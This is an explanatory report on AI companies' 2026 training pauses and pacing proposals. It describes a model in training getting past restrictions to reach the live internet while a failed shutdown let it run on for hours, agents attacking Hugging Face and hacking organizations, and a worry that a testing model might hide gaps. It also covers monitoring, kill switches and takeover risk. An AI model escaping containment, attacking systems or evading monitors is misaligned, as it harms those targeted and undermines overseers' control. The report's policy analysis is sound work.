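On September 20, a model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It announced the decision on September 25. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes two conditions for starting again. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in the restrictions and have people attack the system again to look for others.

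This halt was broader than the one in July because it covered evaluations as well as training. It lasted eleven days, until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company continued its commercial activities during the halt and held its developer conference in San Francisco on September 29. On October 23, about three weeks after the halt ended, OpenAI said that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

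OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. It planned a new training run with improvements to the model's alignment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Discarding a partly trained model is a bigger loss than leaving it idle for eleven days, because it wastes the computing power already used to train it. OpenAI later withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release.

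The September incident reflects badly on how the first pause ended. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on August 28, after deciding that its new security requirements were in place, but had to stop again 23 days later. Kahn took this as a sign that the August improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI wanted to resume training, and it alone decided when it had met the condition for doing so. An outside reviewer might have missed the same gap, but would have had less reason to hurry.

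Whether the framework required the September halt depends on how OpenAI rated the models it stopped training. OpenAI had rated Astra critical three weeks earlier, and the framework requires safeguards for a critical model to sufficiently minimize the risk during development. If the halted models were rated critical, continuing to train them behind a barrier that had just failed would probably have violated that requirement.

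OpenAI wrote that its safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false. A failed assumption is a different kind of trigger from a capability threshold, and in some ways a better one, because it can give the company a reason to stop even when nobody thought to measure the danger. It works only if the company writes down its assumptions and notices when one fails.

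Outsiders cannot assume that a company notices every incident, and if it stops only for those it detects or admits, it will sometimes fail to stop when it should. That September, the independent research group Transluce reported signs of further unauthorized activity by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

A company needs three things to stop a model that is misbehaving. Its monitoring has to raise an alert, someone has to decide to act, and the model then has to stop:

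time to stop = time to alert + time to decide + time to halt

In August, OpenAI set a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged worrying activity. If the system found that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams. The teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

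This rule is a very small conditional pause, and it is stricter than the companies' policies for whole models. When Anthropic and OpenAI were unsure about biological risk in 2025, they added safeguards and went ahead. Under the 30-minute rule, OpenAI stops the job when in doubt. This is practical because OpenAI loses little if it pauses one job for an hour by mistake, whereas a false alarm that stopped all frontier training for a year would cause much greater losses.

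On September 20, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. That was five times as long as the teams were supposed to take to decide.

The failure mattered because monitoring protects nobody unless it leads to a stop. As an invented example, suppose that a model gets past its restrictions in one run out of 20, that monitoring detects this 90 percent of the time, and that the shutdown always works. A model then escapes and keeps going in about one run out of 200. If the shutdown works only half the time, this happens in about one run out of 36, even though the restrictions and the monitoring have not changed. OpenAI's safety case had the same weakness. It assumed that monitoring would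 detect an escape, and monitoring did, but the detection did not lead to a stop for two and a half hours.

OpenAI later introduced a central system for tracking and stopping the models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It connects to every research job that runs a model, including those that generate material for training and evaluation. It is also built to stop model output if it goes down, so a broken shutdown mechanism should no longer leave models running, as happened in September.

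The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. If the new system had existed on September 20 and the person who acknowledged the alarm had immediately ordered a stop, the model would have run for less than 19 minutes after the trouble began, instead of more than two and a half hours. If the teams had used their full half hour to investigate, it would have run for about 46 minutes. Nearly all the remaining delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

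A switch that stops any job in half a minute greatly improves the ability to halt jobs compared with July, when OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done. It makes a long pause easier to carry out, but it doesn't make the company's leaders more willing to order one or to keep it in force when a rival releases a better model.

### Safety cases for training

On September 28, while its most advanced training was still stopped, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for starting and continuing such work. Its paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and how to investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

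Under the proposal, training would wait until someone had shown that it was safe enough, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Nate Soares asked for something similar in 2023, but he also wanted companies to say in advance what would justify going further. OpenAI had not yet done that in any detail.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not fully meet the standard. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behavior. Aircraft engineers have decades of data about how metal fails, while OpenAI has to predict the behavior of a model that does not exist yet. The September safety case had just failed on a much simpler point, because it wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the internet.

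By November 18, OpenAI had built some of this into its procedures. It reported that it trains frontier models without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A model also has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The review before staff use is the more significant addition because companies' early promises mostly covered release. As with the framework, OpenAI carries out the reviews itself.

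Testing the barriers with a model as capable as the one in training may reveal gaps before the model in training finds them. But if the testing model shares the other's faults, it may deliberately leave a gap unreported or overlook the same things.

### Anthropic's risk report and its six-week delay

Anthropic concluded in its August Risk Report that its policy did not require a pause. The company had rewritten the policy in February, and its remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In July, it had judged that Claude Opus 5 was not one.

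As a result, the policy did not directly link a serious incident to a pause. TechSpot noted that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from a test environment and hacked three organizations. Anthropic's rules call for investigating and disclosing such an incident. OpenAI's framework also lacked a direct link to a pause in July, but OpenAI stopped anyway.

On November 30, Anthropic announced a six-week delay, until about January 11, 2027. Reports differ on whether it covers training or only release. Eadicicco's article describes a pause, meant to improve safety, in the general release of new advanced models. Training most likely continued. In an essay from the same month, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects stopping or pausing AI development but argues that companies must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". It would be odd to halt training within weeks of writing that without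 saying that something had changed.

If so, the delay has a narrower effect than either of OpenAI's training pauses. It keeps new models away from malicious customers and gives staff more time to test them and build safeguards, but like any withheld release, it leaves the risks from theft and internal use in place. Anthropic gives up some income from new models, though customers can keep using the old ones. If Anthropic used the six weeks to keep training, its next model could be stronger.

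The delay is also hard to attribute to the written policy, although the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of it earlier in November. Unless one of the policy's two conditions for a delay applied, the company's leaders chose the delay themselves. Version 3.1 had explicitly left them free to do so, and Amodei's essay suggests why they might. He believes that a company in the lead has the most power to pull others toward safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A short delay eases that tension a little while keeping the company in the lead.

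### What caused each stop

Only one of the five stops followed from a threshold that a company had set in advance.

| Stop | Cause | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming | Did the written policy require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Unexpected behavior during staff use | Staff access to one long-running model | Until OpenAI restored limited access | New tests, better training and monitoring | Apparently not |
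| OpenAI, late July | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and other risky research jobs | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment | No |
| OpenAI, August 7 | Astra's test results | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and Astra's release | Varied by job; OpenAI judged Astra ready for release on September 1 | Security and safeguards suitable for a critical model | Yes, once Astra counted as critical |
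| OpenAI, September 20 | A model's access to the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Eleven days | A confirmed fix and further attempts to break the system | Probably, if the models were critical |
| Anthropic, November 30 | A decision by the company, to improve safety | Release of new advanced models, and probably not training | Six weeks planned | The end of the six weeks | Only if one of its two competitive conditions applied |

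The two pauses that stopped the most training both followed incidents, which partly vindicates the critics who thought that a test result alone would not make companies stop. An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, and it also brings outside pressure, as when the July attack led to a Senate investigation. But a policy that relies on incidents takes effect only after something has gone wrong. That may be tolerable while the damage is a breached website or a leaked password, but it would be useless against a catastrophe that happens only once.

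### What the stops cost in a competitive race

OpenAI stopped training without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and none of its conditions for resuming depended on them. This is evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, that a company in a close race cannot stop at all. A few months can separate the leader in this industry from everyone else, yet OpenAI had some of its most advanced training on hold for at least 25 of the 73 days between July 20, when it discovered the attack, and October 1.

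It is weaker evidence that a company would stop when continuing is clearly in its interest. After July, OpenAI had good commercial reasons to get control of its agents, since another attack could bring lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. In the two-company game, those risks lower the payoff from racing, so even a company that cared nothing about catastrophe might have paused for a while. OpenAI also knew roughly what it had to do. It could isolate its systems better, monitor more runs and repair the shutdown mechanism, each of which took days or weeks. No company has yet faced the situation Soares and Karnofsky worried about, in which it stops and then has no idea how to make its model safe.

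Some observers were surprised that OpenAI was the first company to slow down. Mowshowitz quoted the commentator janus, who had thought that most of the people very worried about losing control of AI had left the company. Janus thought a general AI pause would probably be bad, but called this slowdown probably wise and preferred voluntary measures to regulation. According to a TechSpot headline, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that labs that can't control their systems should shut down.

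A pause can also serve as publicity. Announcing that a model may be too good at hacking to release advertises how capable it is, and Astra's delay is open to that suspicion. The September halt is less open to it because OpenAI had to admit that its improved security had failed within weeks and that its automatic shutdown had not worked.

A company short of computing power might also describe an unavoidable delay as a safety measure. Outsiders would need to see its training schedule to rule this out. OpenAI's new monitoring does use a lot of computing power, and a pause frees some up. But a shortage would not explain why OpenAI let jobs resume one at a time as they met its security rules, or why it stopped evaluations, which usually need far less computing power than training. The incidents are enough to explain both training pauses.

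OpenAI's statements suggest that it would not want to stop alone for much longer. It said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wanted rules that would make its rivals stop at the same points.

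## 2025 and 2026: laws, the White House accord and proposals for shared limits

By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves. California and New York have enacted laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the European Union's rules come close to requiring developers to stop when a model is too dangerous.

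### What existing laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Lawmakers chose the revenue threshold to spare smaller labs, though startups dispute that it does, according to Lawfare.

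Each of these companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it assesses its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased model weights. If a company violates its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

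SB 53 therefore requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, but it requires them to stop only if their framework commits them to stopping. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise to pause but not for leaving that promise out, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

A company may also weaken its framework without the state's approval, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise in February 2026 probably did not trigger this rule, because the company had published a separate compliance framework for the California law two months earlier and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

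New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, now closely follows California's law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed went further by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that ban when they amended the act to match California's.

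The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that follows the Code writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and develops, releases or uses a model only if it judges that the model meets them. This is a conditional pause commitment overseen by a regulator. The company can revise its criteria, but it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office, and criteria that are too lax could put it in breach of the Act.

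In August 2026, the EU gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers, as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the market. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would find it hard to halt a training run in California.

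| Law | Publish a framework? | Follow it? | Stop? | Maximum fine | Can the company weaken its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Only if the company's framework requires it | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Only if the company's framework requires it | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
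| EU AI Act and Code | A summary, where this helps to reduce risk | Yes, for companies that signed the Code | Yes, for companies that signed the Code and judge the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but it must inform the AI Office and still comply with the Act |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes of sales, while a 3 percent fine is $1.5 billion, or eleven days of sales. In the two-company game, a fine keeps a company from racing only if it exceeds what the company gains by racing, and $1 million would rarely be enough. Repeated violations or bad publicity could make breaking California's law cost more.

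SB 53's designers wanted the law to produce evidence as well as good behavior. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but says California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Anthropic had supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argued that transparency was no longer enough.

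### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, while OpenAI's most advanced training was still on hold, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

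The accord calls for four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems. An auditor who finds a serious fault therefore reports it to the board, and the company itself decides whether to stop.

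The accord has no capability threshold, no penalty and no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, more internal reporting will help only when executives act on it.

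Congress had not passed anything stronger. Also on September 29, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. It dates from July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

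A law like this would address the technical part of halting capacity, which failed at OpenAI in September, but would not settle who decides when to use the switch.

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) pointed out that the center could not block a model, and that a company could release its model if the center missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed tests modeled on aviation regulation, with government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

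OpenAI wanted the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks, but many of the tests the framework depends on do not exist yet. Khan also warned that if Congress overrode the state laws before those tests existed, companies might face no working state or federal rules for some years.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Proposals for "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, became common after the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to help build the tools for it. The employees wanted an international effort but did not propose a limit. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work, and warned that policymakers might adopt a flawed version if nobody had prepared a better one.

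In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of agents had pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

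He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models are far more informative, and he argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on researchers making good progress in that time.

The September plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Bank regulators already work in a similar way, sometimes stationing supervisors inside the banks they oversee.

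In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
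- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help improve future models until a waiting period had passed, initially 60 to 90 days.
- An agency would pace the frontier by blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, described the powers to block training as close to a license to train. These powers would go well beyond what SB 53 or the White House accord provides. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

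The waiting period would begin whenever a company finished a significantly better model, even without a finding that the model is dangerous, and the agency could lengthen it substantially. The wait would matter more as development speeds up. A 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to the development time if a generation of models takes a year to build, but could more than double it if AI cuts that time to two months. In practice the delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the previous model.

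Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the assumption that the rule would cover every improvement is generous.

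Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself. Lifland estimated that this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, so it affected training as well as release. But other research continued, and in Lifland's model the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Six weeks could still be useful for Anthropic's stated purpose of securing its weights and improving alignment.

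### Perplexity as a shared trigger

A shared limit has to mean the same thing at every company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing one on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The logarithm of perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

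where N is the number of tokens in the test and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower score.

OpenAI runs the test on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, models typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent at the first score and 47 percent at the second. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 percent, but did not know what they would be.

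That uncertainty is Pachocki's reason for using a general measure. A company can set a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks only if someone has thought of the danger and built a test for it. A perplexity limit could apply before anyone knows what a stronger model will be able to do. Under his proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and are becoming less dependable.

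On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

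The measure also has a technical problem. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose one company's model splits a text into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.76 per token, for a total of 988. A rival's model predicts the whole text equally well, so its total is also 988, but it splits the text into 1,690 tokens. Its score per token is therefore about 0.58, so it would already have passed a limit of 0.68.

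Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this only if companies used the same test text. Each company currently uses its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. An outside evaluator could test every model on the same secret text, but it would need access to unreleased models.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a more basic objection on December 4. Perplexity measures what a model learned in pretraining, so if a rule limited only that, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining score, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Pachocki did propose combining perplexity with "other measurements". The example shows that a limit would have to rely heavily on these, and some of them would probably revive the disputes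 companies had over tests in 2025.

### Limits that an auditor can count

The AI Futures Project tried to avoid those disputes by proposing to regulate how companies use their computers. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week after the employees' letter, offers the US government four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

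A longer-lasting rule might require companies to use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. Rivals could then copy the work of any company that secretly used this share to improve its models. The group suggested starting the safety share at about 5 percent, low enough that it would do little harm even if companies in effect used all of it to make models more capable. Auditors could let companies keep some details secret, because a rule to publish everything might discourage researchers from using the most advanced code in safety experiments.

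Another option resembles Amodei's waiting period, but lasts about nine months. The last option would set a maximum risk, with independent assessors judging each company. The group's example allows each company a 1 percent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies over 18 months, the total chance is about 42 percent (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 54). The assessors in the example put the risk of racing at full speed at 75 percent. The group accepted that 42 percent was enormously high. It was very unsure of the real risks and chose the numbers only to illustrate the proposal.

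It proposed that strict pacing begin at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Team members' median estimates for that date ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to begin strict pacing immediately, but all supported trying a moderate version.

Limits set as a share of computing power are crude, since 5 percent may be too much for a very dangerous model and needlessly little for a safe one. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The AI Futures Project agreed in the summer that a well-run system based on risk would be best, but warned that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. By December, Lifland was arguing against capability thresholds and for limits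 on the computing power used for AI research.

On September 3, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Congress. The five signatories, state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California, expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation.

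| Proposal | Trigger | Who verifies | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None proposed | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project, summer | AI that can replace human software engineers, or earlier | Outside or government auditors with access inside companies | The US government |
| State lawmakers, September | Left to the labs to negotiate | Independent third parties | Not specified |
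| Amodei, November | A significantly more capable model for the wait; capability thresholds without matching safeguards for a block | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | A government agency |
| OpenAI, November | Perplexity and other measures, with no first limit yet | Not specified | Not specified |

Only Amodei and the AI Futures Project name someone outside the companies who could order a stop, and both proposals would need legislation or government action. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Parekh noted that a federal bill would still need the president's signature. Trump said in September that AI companies should police themselves.

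### Antitrust, regulatory capture and China

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

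This objection applies most strongly to the state lawmakers' framework because rivals would negotiate it directly. A law ordering each company to wait 60 days largely avoids the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal. This is another advantage of legislation over the agreement among large labs that Simeon Campos suggested in 2023, which would have needed the government's permission.

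A second complaint is that the leading companies want rules that protect their own position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted such accusations in June, and in December Axios reported that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Compliance costs a small company relatively more, but a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leader most, and the leader is often Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as also wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply, two things a company looking for protection would be unlikely to ask for.

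Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious of Anthropic's power, but this led him to question whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection to self-regulation applies more strongly to the White House accord, which Sacks welcomed, than to a law that puts an agency in charge.

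Competition with China is the hardest objection to answer, because an American law cannot bind Chinese companies. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips can help preserve it.

The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and algorithms. On these figures, a 60 to 90 day wait might set US companies back two to five months, which is less than the year China would need. Racing is also risky if security is weak. China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it, so a slower company with better security might end up further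 ahead.

Those arguments support a delay of months. Lifland thought learning to build superintelligence safely would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The two governments have so far taken a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
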